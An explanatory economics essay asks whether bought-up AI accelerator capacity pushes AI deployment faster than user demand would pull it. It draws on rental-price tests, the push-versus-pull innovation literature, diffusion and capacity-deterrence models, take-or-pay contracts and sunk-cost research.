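# Does Hardware Supply Push AI Deployment Faster Than Demand Would Pull It?

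## What does it mean to say that hardware pushes AI deployment?

AI systems run on accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). Companies now buy these chips in enormous quantities. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. The usual explanation is that customers want AI and companies are building what it takes to serve them. Some observers suspect that companies also bring AI into use faster than customers would have asked for it, because they have already bought the chips and need work for them.

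That suspected effect is called supply push. Demand pull is the ordinary case, where companies invest because buyers are willing to pay the full cost of AI. Both affect deployment, meaning AI in real use. Analysts measure deployment by tasks done, active users, or tokens, which are words or parts of words that AI companies use to count and sell their output.

### From order to user

Chip production starts with a forecast of demand. Nvidia designs accelerators but owns no chip factories, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) says the company builds products ahead of the orders it expects because supplies can take more than twelve months to arrive. It pays suppliers deposits and places orders that it cannot cancel. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung make the silicon wafers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply memory, and contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai assemble and test the product. Nvidia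 owns the stock until a customer takes delivery, so it bears the loss if demand falls short of its forecast. In early 2025, it took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus H20 chips and purchase obligations after the US government began to require a licence for selling them to China.

The next owner is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud and internet companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that chips owned by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle provided 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave in the US, own a smaller share.

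The owner installs the chip in a data centre, connects it to power and cooling, and then uses it or rents it out. Google does both. According to Epoch AI, its chips serve its own AI lab, Google DeepMind, as well as other parts of the company and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing capacity probably does not go to the leading labs.

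Renters buy hours of chip time. Some pay as they go, but according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, most of its customers sign take-or-pay contracts, under which they pay for a fixed amount of capacity over several years whether or not they use it. The average contract runs for about five years, and CoreWeave borrows against these contracts to buy more hardware. CoreWeave still owns the chips, but the customer pays for the idle hours. The pressure to find work for a chip, and so to push deployment, falls on whoever loses money when it is idle, which is often not the company that owns it.

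The renter then uses its hours for training, which builds a model, or for inference, which runs a finished model for its users. Inference turns hours into tokens. The end user owns no hardware and may pay by the token, by monthly subscription, or not at all.

In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying, "Without compute, there's no way to generate tokens." He added that without tokens, revenue cannot grow. He is right that chips are necessary, but it doesn't follow that someone will pay enough for the tokens to cover the cost of the chips.

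### Capacity, use, adoption and usefulness

Much of the argument about AI hardware goes wrong because people confuse quantities that can move separately, such as spending and installed capacity. Capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) becomes installed capacity only when the building has power. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes how shortages of equipment and labour, along with slow permits, are holding up data-centre projects. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had contracts for about 3.1 gigawatts of power and a little over 0.85 gigawatts in operation. By June 2026, it had about 3.7 gigawatts under contract and about 1.5 in operation (The Energy Mag, 2026).

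Installed capacity can also grow without more AI reaching the public. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing for inference and the other half for research and training. A chip running an experiment counts as fully used in a data-centre operator's records but adds nothing to deployment that year.

Use, measured in tokens processed, can rise while capacity stays the same, because engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens out of the same chip. Adoption is the number of people or firms that use AI at all. It jumps when a software company adds an assistant to a product that millions already have, even if most of them try it only once. Token counts can also rise sharply with no new users, when existing users give longer jobs to AI agents (programs that carry out many steps on their own).

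Usefulness is what the user gains compared with doing the job another way, and it is the hardest to observe. If a better model solves a problem in half the tokens, use falls even though usefulness rises. Rising token counts are therefore weak evidence of whether AI is worth having.

### Three versions of the claim

In its strong version, the claim is that money already spent drives AI into use whether or not the AI is useful. Jacobin's *Nobody Asked for AI* (2026) attributes the boom to the investment decisions of concentrated capital, explicitly not to consumer demand, and counts $1 trillion of capital investment by the big technology companies since the boom began. An undated opinion post, *Don't Push AI Down Our Throats*, suggests a motive for pushing AI into use when it imagines the companies complaining about their idle chips: "They have to be put to work!" But companies could have invested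 without customer demand and still be left with chips that nobody wants to use. The strong version therefore also requires that owners have some way of getting people to use AI they don't value, such as switching it on by default in products people already need.

In the moderate version, extra hardware speeds up adoption, but people still use AI because it is useful to them. An owner who has already paid for an accelerator does better to rent it out cheaply than to leave it idle, so a large stock of chips lowers the price of AI and attracts users who would not have paid more. Those users choose AI freely, and it is worth at least what they pay for it. Without the extra hardware, the same people might have started a few years later, when AI had become cheap enough for other reasons.

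A third view, opposed to both, is that investment only follows demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in a letter to shareholders that the company was not investing about $200 billion in 2026 "on a hunch", and pointed to customer commitments, including one of more than $100 billion from OpenAI. A signed commitment is good evidence that Amazon has a buyer, but weaker evidence of what users will want, because OpenAI signed on the basis of its own forecast of that demand.

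The moderate version is compatible with strong demand. *Power Couple?* (2026), a formal model of AI growth and investment in renewable energy, separates market-led from resource-led growth and treats the size of the potential market as a different variable, so growth can be resource-led whether the market is limited or strong. Likewise, supply push can occur when demand for AI is very large, because capacity can still run ahead of it.

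### The full-cost benchmark

To judge whether hardware pushes AI deployment "faster than demand would pull it", we need a baseline for demand. The natural baseline is the amount of AI that people would use if they had to pay its full cost. It has to include a price because some people will use almost anything if it is free.

The running cost of an installed accelerator is what its owner spends to keep it working for an hour, mainly on power and upkeep. Its full cost also includes the purchase price, spread over its working life, and a normal return for the investor. Demand pull is the use that buyers would pay full cost for, since an investor who foresaw that use would still have built the capacity. Supply push is any additional use that occurs because the capacity already exists.

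Suppose, for example, that an accelerator costs 50 cents an hour to run and another $2 an hour to pay off, for a full cost of $2.50 an hour. If buyers would rent a million accelerators at that price, the benchmark is a million accelerators.

If owners have installed only 700,000 accelerators, renters bid the price up to perhaps $3.50 and every chip is busy. If owners have installed 1.5 million, a third would stand idle at $2.50, so owners cut the price until renters take them all, say at $1.50. That is a poor return on the investment but still three times the running cost, so owners keep every chip running, and again all are busy. Use is now 500,000 accelerators above the benchmark, and all of that excess is supply push.

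A full data centre is weak evidence of strong demand. When capacity is fixed and prices are free to move, use fills the capacity whether demand is strong or weak, and the difference shows up in the price. *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI is absorbing new data-centre capacity as soon as builders finish it and that vacancies are shrinking around the world. This is consistent with a shortage, but also with a glut that owners are clearing at a discount.

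The popular comparison of a year's spending with a year's revenue is no substitute for the benchmark either. *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* (Cooter, 2026) reports one such comparison, a forecast by the research firm Gartner. But Amazon expects its chips and servers to last five or six years and its data centres more than thirty, so in any period of fast growth, spending comes well before the income it produces. CoreWeave lost $1.2 billion on revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025 while more than doubling its active power, and the loss alone doesn't show whether its customers were paying full cost. If revenue were still short several years after the chips went into service, that would be much stronger evidence that they were not.

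The benchmark also rises as models improve, because people will pay full cost for more uses of them, so capacity that was excessive when it opened may be too small two years later. Supply push can therefore be temporary, but it can still matter because it brings AI to people earlier.

### A test from prices and quantities

Nobody can observe the benchmark directly, but prices and quantities together partly reveal it. In a diagram with the number of accelerators in use on the horizontal axis and the hourly price on the vertical axis, demand slopes down because more renters come in as the price falls. Supply is flat at the running cost until all the installed chips are working, then vertical, because even a very high price can't produce more chips this month. The market price is where demand meets the vertical part of the supply line. Full cost is a horizontal line above running cost, and the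 benchmark lies where demand crosses it.

Over time both the demand line and the wall move to the right. When demand moves faster, use and price rise together, which indicates demand pull. When the wall moves faster, use rises while the price falls, because owners have to lower the price to find more renters. But a falling price alone doesn't establish supply push. In the example, a drop from $3.50 to $2.60 would mean that builders were catching up with a shortage, and every renter would still be paying more than full cost. Rising use counts as supply push only once the price has fallen below the full cost of $2.50.

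This is textbook economics, and economists have recently used the same reasoning to explain inflation. Shapiro (2022), in *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?*, classified more than 100 categories of American consumer spending each month as driven by demand, driven by supply, or ambiguous. He predicted each category's price and quantity from the previous ten years, then attributed the difference to demand if both were above or both below the prediction, and to supply if they missed in opposite directions. If either was too close to its prediction, he labelled the category ambiguous. By this method, supply factors explained about half of the rise in inflation above its pre-pandemic level, and demand about a third. Konczal (2023), in *Supply Side Expansion Has Driven the Decline in Inflation*, built on the method and found that prices fell while quantities rose in 73 per cent of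 123 categories, which he read as a sign of expanding supply.

Only part of Shapiro's method applies to AI. He uses unexpected changes in prices and quantities so that he doesn't mistake long-run trends, such as those caused by better technology, for shifts in supply or demand. In AI, better technology accounts for much of the change, and the market for renting modern accelerators is too young to have a settled trend to subtract. Telling such shifts from the trend therefore requires comparing the price with full cost.

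Better software is the main reason falling token prices can be mistaken for a glut of chips. Say an accelerator rents for $2.50 an hour and produces a million tokens in that time. If engineers double its output, the cost of a million tokens falls to $1.25 and use grows, while the chip's owner still recovers its full cost. Anyone looking only at token prices would see a glut. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) treats software and architectural efficiency as the only workable way to serve more requests when chips are scarce, so token prices can fall during a shortage. New chips have a similar effect. Nvidia advertises a cost per token up to ten times lower for its Vera Rubin platform than for Blackwell, the previous generation. The hourly rent of a particular accelerator model is a better indicator of scarcity than token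 prices, although that rent also drops when a better model comes out.

The test also depends on buyers spending money they expect to earn back from users, but they may be spending investors' money. An AI company with fresh capital can rent chips at or above full cost and sell the tokens below full cost. The rental market then shows healthy demand pull even though users are paying less than full cost. Some of that capital comes from the chip seller. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia put more than $70 billion into shares of partners and customers in a single fiscal year, and that critics call its investments in customers such as OpenAI and CoreWeave circular. The test therefore has to cover both the rent that AI companies pay for chips and the price that users pay for AI. Where the results differ, the users' price is the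 better guide to what demand alone would have supported.

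## What has research on innovation found about push and pull?

Economists have argued about push and pull since the 1960s, but mostly about where inventions come from. In a demand-pull account, inventors work on whatever buyers will pay for. In a technology-push account, new knowledge makes new products possible and a market forms afterwards. Supply push differs from technology push because it starts with equipment that somebody has already bought rather than with a discovery. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence for the other, though both bear on whether suppliers can get ahead of their customers.

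### Patents and investment

The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known case for demand in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966). He counted US patents on capital goods, the machines and equipment that businesses use, grouped them by the industry that would use them, and compared the counts with each industry's investment. According to *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (Scherer, 1982), the sample covered up to 23 industries, including oil refining, glass, sugar and railroads, over periods between 1936 and 1950. An industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents aimed at it, and differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the differences in patenting.

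Schmookler also sorted a separate set of patents, from large corporations, by the industry that made the invention. The link between patents and that industry's sales was only about half as strong. He argued that some industries, such as chemicals and electronics, can draw on richer scientific knowledge and so invent more per dollar of sales, but that their inventions go to whichever industries have the demand.

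Schmookler's sample leaned towards older industries and included only 6 to 8 per cent of US patents, so Scherer repeated the test on broader data. He took 15,112 patents issued to 443 large US corporations in 1976 and 1977, and four students read them to identify which industry had made each invention and which would use it. Across 245 manufacturing industries, investment accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in capital-goods inventions. An industry that invested 10 per cent more had about 7 per cent more inventions intended for its use. For industrial materials, demand accounted for only 15 to 20 per cent of the variation.

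Scherer then looked at the industries that made the inventions. Their sales alone accounted for 24 per cent of the variation in patenting. When he also allowed for differences between seven classes of technology, such as organic chemicals and electronics, the figure rose to 81 per cent. Patenting therefore depended on demand, but also heavily on what inventors knew how to do.

Schmookler's result is hard to apply to AI because he used investment to measure demand. That is reasonable for a sugar refiner that buys machinery to make more sugar, but with AI the investment is what needs explaining. If we counted all data centre spending as demand, we would find demand pull by definition.

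### What counts as demand?

In *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, Mowery and Rosenberg (1979) reviewed a group of studies, widely quoted in policy debates, which had concluded that market demand "calls forth" innovation. They found that most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included influences other than demand, and that the studies asked different questions, so their results could not be combined. They did not deny that demand matters, but they objected that researchers had looked at demand and ignored supply.

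*A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) describes a study in which Myers and Marquis (1969) interviewed firms about their successful innovations. The main trigger was market factors in 45 per cent of cases, manufacturing factors in 30 per cent, and a technical opportunity in 21 per cent. Myers and Marquis combined the market and manufacturing cases and concluded that three quarters of the innovations were responses to demand. But a manufacturing trigger, such as a factory manager wanting a cheaper way to make the same product, is not evidence that customers want more of that product.

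Chidamber and Kon also restate Mowery and Rosenberg's stricter test, that demand pull requires a demonstrable shift in the demand curve facing the firm. Higher sales alone are not enough, since a firm can sell more by cutting its price. Looking at prices and quantities together allows the same distinction in the market for accelerators.

The answer also depends on how far back a researcher looks. Chidamber and Kon found that studies of single firms and projects tend to favour pull, while studies of whole economies and individual case histories give mixed results. One of their examples of push is a history of high-fructose corn syrup that covers 1932 to 1972 and traces the sweetener to medical research on cell metabolism. A study of AI would probably find pull if it started with a cloud company's order book, and push if it started with decades of university research on neural networks.

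Other researchers tried to move past the choice between push and pull. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, objected that demand-pull theories treat progress as a choice among technologies that already exist, and that technology-push theories leave out the economy. He proposed that engineers work within a technological paradigm, a cluster of possible solutions to a problem together with the skills and knowledge they require. Economic and institutional forces help select the paradigm, but Dosi thought the outcome was not fixed in advance and offered no mathematical model to predict it. Kline and Rosenberg (1986) replaced the straight line from science to market with a feedback model, in which designers return to earlier stages when users or factories run into problems. According to *Pushes and Pulls* (2013), a history of the demand-pull model, researchers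 absorbed demand into models with many factors, and the pure demand-pull model then disappeared from the literature.

### Drugs, wind turbines and memory chips

Later economists looked for changes in demand that inventors could not have caused. Acemoglu and Linn (2004) used the ageing of the US baby boomers, which made the market for some kinds of drug grow and others shrink. Companies brought out more new drugs where the market was growing, and the increase was more than proportional to the growth in the market. This is much better evidence for pull than Schmookler's, because drug research did not cause the changes in market size.

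Nemet (2009) found a limit to that effect in Californian wind power. Government incentives created a large market for turbines in the early 1980s, but inventors filed fewer highly cited patents just as the market took off. Hötte (2023), in *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, cites this work for the view that demand policies are better at spreading and gradually improving an existing technology than at prompting radical inventions. Dawid, Pellegrino and Vivarelli find that past sales encourage firms to develop new products more than new production processes.

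The study closest in subject to AI chips is Kim and Lee (2009), *Measuring the role of technology-push and demand-pull in the dynamic development*, which examines DRAM, the working memory of computers. It uses yearly world shipments and prices from 1974 to 1998 for seven generations of chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, each storing four times as much as the one before.

In their model, buyers choose between an old and a new generation according to quality and price. Technology push is the supplier's incentive to bring out the better chip. Demand pull is the extra value that the supplier expects buyers to see in it, less the extra price. The difference between them comes down to

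push − pull = (1 − β) × (new price − old price) / α,

where α is the weight buyers put on quality and β the weight they put on price. Kim and Lee report that push is much stronger than pull early in a generation's life and that the gap then falls away, in a curve shaped like an L. The 256-kilobit chip was an exception. Demand for it grew so fast between 1982 and 1985 that pull was strong from the start.

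That curve is weak evidence because much of it comes from the formula. Kim and Lee estimate one α and one β for each generation, so only the price difference can change within a generation, and the curve largely shows how the newer chip's price premium shrinks. Whether push or pull is ahead depends on whether β is above or below one, but β also depends on the unit of price. It would be a hundred times smaller in cents than in dollars.

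They also conclude that buyers became more sensitive to price, since β rose from 0.001 for the 4-kilobit chip to 0.389 for the 16-megabit one. But the average price of a megabit fell from $1,228 to less than $5 over the same generations. β multiplied by the average price stays between about 0.8 and 1.8, so a one per cent price cut had a broadly similar effect on buyers throughout.

Kim and Lee's description of the industry is more useful. DRAM makers raced to release each generation before their rivals because whoever reached large volumes first had the lowest costs. Chip companies still have this reason to build early, whether or not customers are asking. But Kim and Lee count chips shipped, so their data cannot show what happened to the extra memory during the industry's booms and gluts.

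### When suppliers grow, do their customers grow?

Hötte's study is the closest to the question about AI hardware because she examined, among other things, whether an industry produces more after its suppliers expand. She followed 307 US manufacturing industries from 1977 to 2012 at five-year intervals and linked them in two networks, one based on the goods they buy from each other and the other on citations between their patents.

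For the network of goods, she tested whether an industry's output was higher when its main suppliers, those providing at least 5 per cent of its inputs, had produced more in the previous snapshot, five years earlier. She allowed for the industry's past size, wages, investment and other factors. A rise of one per cent in the suppliers' combined output was associated with a rise of 0.087 to 0.105 per cent in the industry's own output, depending on what else was in the regression. So if the suppliers doubled their output, the industry would be about 6 to 8 per cent larger five years later than it would otherwise have been. Hötte calls the effect small, and it is much smaller than the one she finds for suppliers' patents. Growth among an industry's customers had no positive effect on its output.

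There are several reasons to treat the figure with caution:

- The link is strongest after 2000 and in metals, machinery and electronics, and it fades when Hötte uses a different statistical method (a weighted fixed-effects regression).
- Her main method uses older values of the variables to separate cause from mere persistence. A standard check on whether those older values are suitable, the Sargan test, rejects them in these regressions, although the test is prone to false alarms.
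- The measure rises when suppliers grow for any reason, and also when an industry switches to a larger supplier. Hötte reads a rise as a positive supply shock, but suppliers may have grown because they expected their customers to want more.

The most important limitation here is that Hötte's regression cannot separate supply push from a supplier's response to expected demand. If a maker of server parts expands because it expects computer manufacturers to need them, and computer output then rises, the regression would record an effect of supply on the customer. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the parts became cheap relative to their full cost, which her data do not show.

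Hötte's study also leaves out most AI users, because it covers only manufacturing and the companies that rent accelerators mostly sell software and services. It does capture an earlier wave of computing hardware, since semiconductors became the largest of its 307 industries by output in the last years of the sample. Hötte warns against assuming that push will remain dominant once information technology improves in small steps and spreads to more users.

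### From invention to use

Most of this research explains why someone invented a better machine or why an industry grew. Economists treat how quickly people start using a machine once it exists as a separate subject, called diffusion. In *Technological Diffusion*, Stoneman (1985) argued that the benefits of technical progress come from applying innovations rather than generating them. According to a summary of their review, Mowery and Rosenberg objected that some supposed studies of invention were really about diffusion. Those studies would be more relevant to AI hardware.

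Many models of diffusion describe only the buyers. Thirtle and Ruttan cover two standard ones in *The Role of Demand and Supply in the Generation and Diffusion of Technical Change*. In the logistic model, adoption follows an S-shaped curve. It starts slowly, speeds up as people learn from existing users, and levels off when few non-users remain. In a threshold model, each buyer adopts when their gain exceeds the cost. Buyers differ in how much they would gain, so more of them adopt as the price falls.

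But suppliers make the machines and set that price. Stoneman and Ireland studied their role in *The role of supply factors in the diffusion of new process technology* (1983). The following example shows how suppliers can change the adoption curve.

Suppose 1,000 factories could use a new machine, and its value to them is spread evenly from $0 to $100,000. At a price of $80,000, 200 factories buy one. The makers then cut the cost of making it to $50,000, and at that price 500 factories would want one. If the makers can build 300 machines a year, the other 300 factories can get theirs within a year. If they can build only 100 a year, it takes three years, and they can charge about $70,000 in the first year, $60,000 in the second and $50,000 in the third. Adoption then rises by 100 factories a year because of the makers' limited capacity, although the machine's value to each factory hasn't changed.

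A maker with no rivals might choose that slow path even if it had capacity to spare, because it earns more by selling at a high price to the buyers willing to pay the most before lowering the price for the rest. This works less well if buyers expect the price cuts and wait. Competing makers cannot hold the price up for long, so adoption follows their costs more closely. If they have built far too much capacity, they may sell for less than $50,000 to keep their plants busy, in which case more than 500 factories will buy, and the extra sales are supply push.

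Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, used a formal model to compare adoption when sellers have market power, when buyers have it, when neither does, and when the outcome is best for society. In his model, adoption spreads out over time because later adopters gain less and the cost of adopting falls, even if firms don't try to outmanoeuvre each other. He also found that a joint venture adopts an innovation more slowly than firms do under other market structures. Stoneman later listed market structure among suppliers as an issue for research on diffusion.

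### What follows for AI hardware

If these models carry over, the effect of hardware on AI use depends on who sets the price and how much capacity they have built. An accelerator maker with few rivals can keep its price well above cost, which slows the spread of AI. Cloud companies that own large numbers of the same chip and compete for the same renters speed it up, especially when they have capacity to fill. Both can happen at once, so a high price for new chips does not rule out cheap rental of old ones. During a shortage, the growth of AI use may depend more on how fast factories and power companies can deliver than on how much people want AI. Once the shortage ends, use could jump even if AI is worth no more to its users than before.

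Hötte's result suggests that this effect exists but is modest, at least for an average manufacturing industry over five years. Her 0.1 per cent does not carry over directly to AI. The industries she studied could usually buy what they needed, so extra supply made little difference, whereas a company that cannot get accelerators may not be able to offer its product at all. AI capacity has also been growing far faster than a typical supplier industry in her sample, and we cannot infer from a regression on slow growth what happens after several doublings in a few years.

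The diffusion models also have a limitation that matters more for AI than for factory machinery. In these models, a technology is adopted when someone buys the equipment, which is reasonable if the buyer is a factory that needs the machine on its own production line. But a cloud company buys accelerators for others to use, and those users may still have to reorganise their work before AI helps them. Under the models' definition, AI hardware has spread when Microsoft or Amazon takes delivery, even if its intended users have not started using it.

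## How could money already spent on chips raise AI use?

Once a cloud company has taken delivery of its accelerators, it can recover only part of what it paid, by reselling them at a loss. Economics textbooks teach that the rest is a sunk cost and should not affect later decisions. Guenzel (2025) notes in *In Too Deep* that Brealey, Myers and Allen tell readers of their finance textbook to "Forget Sunk Costs." A company that paid $50,000 for a chip has the same options as one that got the same chip for free, and both should choose whichever earns the most. Taken literally, this rule seems to imply that past spending on chips doesn't raise AI use.

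Money already spent on chips can raise AI use because the spending left a working chip behind. The company can now offer that chip's hours very cheaply. It may also have signed contracts or borrowed money to get the chip, and its rivals may have changed their plans because the chip exists. None of this requires anyone to make a mistake, but people also commit the sunk cost fallacy and use things more because they paid a lot for them. Comparing a company that bought a chip with one that won the same chip in a raffle helps to separate the two effects. The winner would rent the chip out as cheaply as the buyer would, but only the buyer could feel pressed to use it to avoid wasting the money.

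### Expensive to buy, cheap to run

The owner of an accelerator makes two decisions at different times. Before buying, it compares the rent it expects with the full cost. After buying, it compares the rent with the running cost alone, because the purchase price is gone either way. Let c be the running cost per hour, k the rest of the full cost, and p the rent. The owner

builds if the average p it expects over the chip's life is at least c + k, and

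keeps the chip running if p today is at least c.

While the rent lies between c and c + k, nobody has a reason to add chips or switch any off. Capacity therefore grows quickly when rents are high and shrinks slowly when they are low.

For AI hardware, there is a wide gap between the rent that justifies buying a chip and the rent that justifies keeping it running. Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, put the cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with its networking and storage, at about $3.9 million for a typical hyperscaler, or $54,000 a chip. Rounded down to $50,000 and spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, that is $1.14 an hour. If running the chip costs another 40 cents an hour, a buyer has to expect a rent of at least $1.54. Once the chip is installed, the owner does better to rent it out at any price above 40 cents than to switch it off, so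 the rent can fall by 74 per cent before switching off makes sense.

The 40 cents is an assumption, and a hyperscaler probably pays less. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. That operating cost is about 10 cents an hour for each kilowatt, or 12 cents for the 1.2 kilowatts a GB200 chip draws, not counting the equipment around it. Epoch AI puts the full cost at about $8.5 billion a year, of which running cost is about a tenth. If income just covered the full cost, it could fall by almost 90 per cent before the owner would be better off closing the whole site.

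The $1.14 also leaves out the investor's return, which depends on who is investing. Epoch AI's model charges 24 per cent of the servers' price each year to cover their loss of value and the return, which brings the $50,000 chip to $1.37 an hour before running costs. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership* assumes that capital costs a medium-sized company 20 per cent a year, against 5 to 10 per cent for a hyperscaler. At 20 per cent, the same chip must earn $1.91 an hour. The smaller company will therefore wait for a much higher rent before it builds. But once it owns the chips, it too will keep them running as long as the rent exceeds their running cost.

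Meta doesn't rent computing power to outsiders (Rajgopal, 2026, *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*), but the same reasoning applies inside the company. If some of its chips would otherwise be idle, a new AI feature costs Meta only the electricity and upkeep, so managers can approve features that would never have justified buying a chip. If the chips are all busy, running the feature means giving up the value of the work it displaces.

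CoreWeave has signed contracts that keep Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, in use into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The article attributes this to power constraints and older infrastructure. But owners would also keep old chips running in a glut if the rent covered the cost of power, so their continued use is not evidence of either constraints or a glut.

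A resold chip stays on the market under a new owner. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) found that second-hand A100s were selling for $1,900 by March 2026, 84.2 per cent below their launch price. A buyer at that price who runs the chip for three more years has to recover only about 7 cents an hour on top of the running cost. The sale returns some money to the first owner but none to the industry as a whole, and the new owner can rent the chip out for very little and still make a profit.

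How much these low prices raise AI use depends on how many more buyers they attract and on whether owners compete for those buyers or leave chips idle to keep rental prices up.

### Building ahead of rivals

A company may also build early to change what its competitors do. The economist Michael Spence (1977) modelled an established firm that holds more capacity than it needs. If a newcomer entered the market, the firm could expand its output and push the price below the newcomer's costs, so the newcomer stays away. The spare capacity can deter entry even while idle, so in this model building too much does not by itself lead to more use.

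Avinash Dixit (1980) objected that a newcomer should ask whether the established firm would want to expand after entry. If expanding would reduce the firm's own profit, its threat to expand is not credible. In Dixit's model, the firm installs only capacity that it would use, and it is willing to use that capacity because the money is already spent.

Suppose two cloud companies each have a full cost of $2.50 per chip-hour, including 50 cents of running cost. Renters will take 400,000 chips at $4.50 an hour, and every additional 50,000 chips lowers the rent by 50 cents. If the companies build at the same time, each does best with 200,000 chips given what the other is doing, and the rent is $4.50. If one builds first, it does best with 300,000 chips, and its rival then does best with 150,000. The rent is then $4.00, and the first company makes $450,000 an hour above full cost instead of $400,000.

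Announcing 300,000 chips without buying them wouldn't have been enough. If the first company could still change its mind after its rival had settled on 150,000, it would buy only 225,000, because each chip beyond that would add less to its income than the $2.50 an hour it costs. Once the chips are installed, using another one adds only 50 cents an hour to its costs, so the company wants to use all 300,000.

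AI use in the example rises from 400,000 chips to 450,000 because one company committed its money early. This isn't supply push, because the rent is still well above full cost, and renters would have taken 600,000 chips at $2.50. When a few large companies race to build, they bring use closer to the amount buyers would pay full cost for, but they don't necessarily push it past that amount.

David Kreps and José Scheinkman (1983) modeled two firms that fix their capacity first and then compete on price. In their model, the firms avoid a price war that would drive rents down to running cost, because both see it coming and build less. In the example, each company would install 200,000 chips and charge $4.50. Neither would gain by undercutting the other, since it would have no spare chips for the customers it won.

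That result depends on the companies knowing demand when they build. If they overestimate it, they end up in the price war they meant to avoid. Rents therefore fall below full cost only if somebody has misjudged demand or is willing to lose money for years to win a market. All three models predate cloud computing, and they are hard to test on today's spending because a company that wants to discourage rivals and a company that simply expects strong demand both order early and in bulk.

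### Take-or-pay contracts and debt

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer has already committed the money, so using an idle chip for an extra hour costs the customer nothing. An AI company with such a contract might have a job worth 30 cents an hour, too little to justify renting a chip on the open market. If running a chip costs 50 cents an hour in electricity and upkeep, the chip's owner wouldn't run the job either. The AI company will, unless the contract bills it separately for power. Take-or-pay can therefore lead sensible customers to run chips for work that is worth less than the electricity and upkeep it uses.

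Money already spent on chips raises AI use only when the company has spare chip-hours. If it has more work than its chips can handle, using an hour for one job means giving up what the next-best job would have earned. The effect also shrinks if the contract allows subletting, because using an hour that somebody else would rent for $1 means giving up that $1. Spare hours may also go to research or training rather than deployment.

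Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, describe a similar incentive in American professional basketball. Teams take turns picking new players in an annual draft. By 1997, first-round picks typically had "pay or play" contracts, which guaranteed their salaries even if the team cut them, while second-round picks usually did not. A coach choosing between two equally good players therefore has a reason to use the first-round pick, whom the team has to pay anyway, and a spectator could easily mistake this for stubbornness about a costly choice.

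Debt can push a company to rent out chips it would otherwise leave idle. It usually doesn't change which rent is most profitable, because the company owes interest whether or not its chips are busy. But while a company with plenty of cash might leave some chips idle this year rather than sign a three-year rental at a poor price, one with a loan payment due next month may have to sign. If it can't pay, the lender can take the chips and sell them, and the new owner can then charge less because it paid less. Debt of this kind is likely to become more important. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

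### The sunk-cost fallacy

The sunk cost fallacy is using something more, or continuing to pay for it, because of what it has already cost. Arkes and Blumer (1985) ran the best-known experiment on it in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They randomly charged the first 60 buyers of Ohio University Theater season tickets the normal $15, $13 or $8, and counted their ticket stubs, leaving out six people who had bought as couples. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, six to nine months after the purchase, the groups did not differ significantly.

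The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The groups had only 17 to 19 people each, and the difference barely reaches statistical significance on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. It is also odd that a $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 one.

Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine being president of an airline company whose rival had just launched a better plane than the one they were developing. When the company had already spent $10 million and the project was 90 per cent complete, 41 of 48 students would have spent the rest of the money to finish it. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would have put its last $1 million into such a plane. In a repeat with other students, those told about the earlier spending also gave the plane a better chance of financial success, 41 per cent against 34 per cent. The scenario closely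 resembles a company reluctant to drop an AI project, but the money was imaginary. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, reproduced the usual effect with hypothetical scenarios but found the reverse with real money. The more people had invested at the start, the less likely they were to continue.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Ho, Png and Reza (2017), in *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars*, tracked 8,264 cars of a single brand sold in Singapore between 2000 and 2013, using the distance recorded at each service. The government there charges heavily for new cars and refunds only part of the charge when an owner gives up the car. The part the owner can't recover, the sunk cost, varies with government quotas and import prices. Doubling it was associated with about 3 per cent more driving (an elasticity of 0.048).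 From 2009 to 2013, government policy raised the sunk cost by about S$13,000, which they estimate increased driving by 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6 per cent, during the first four years of ownership.

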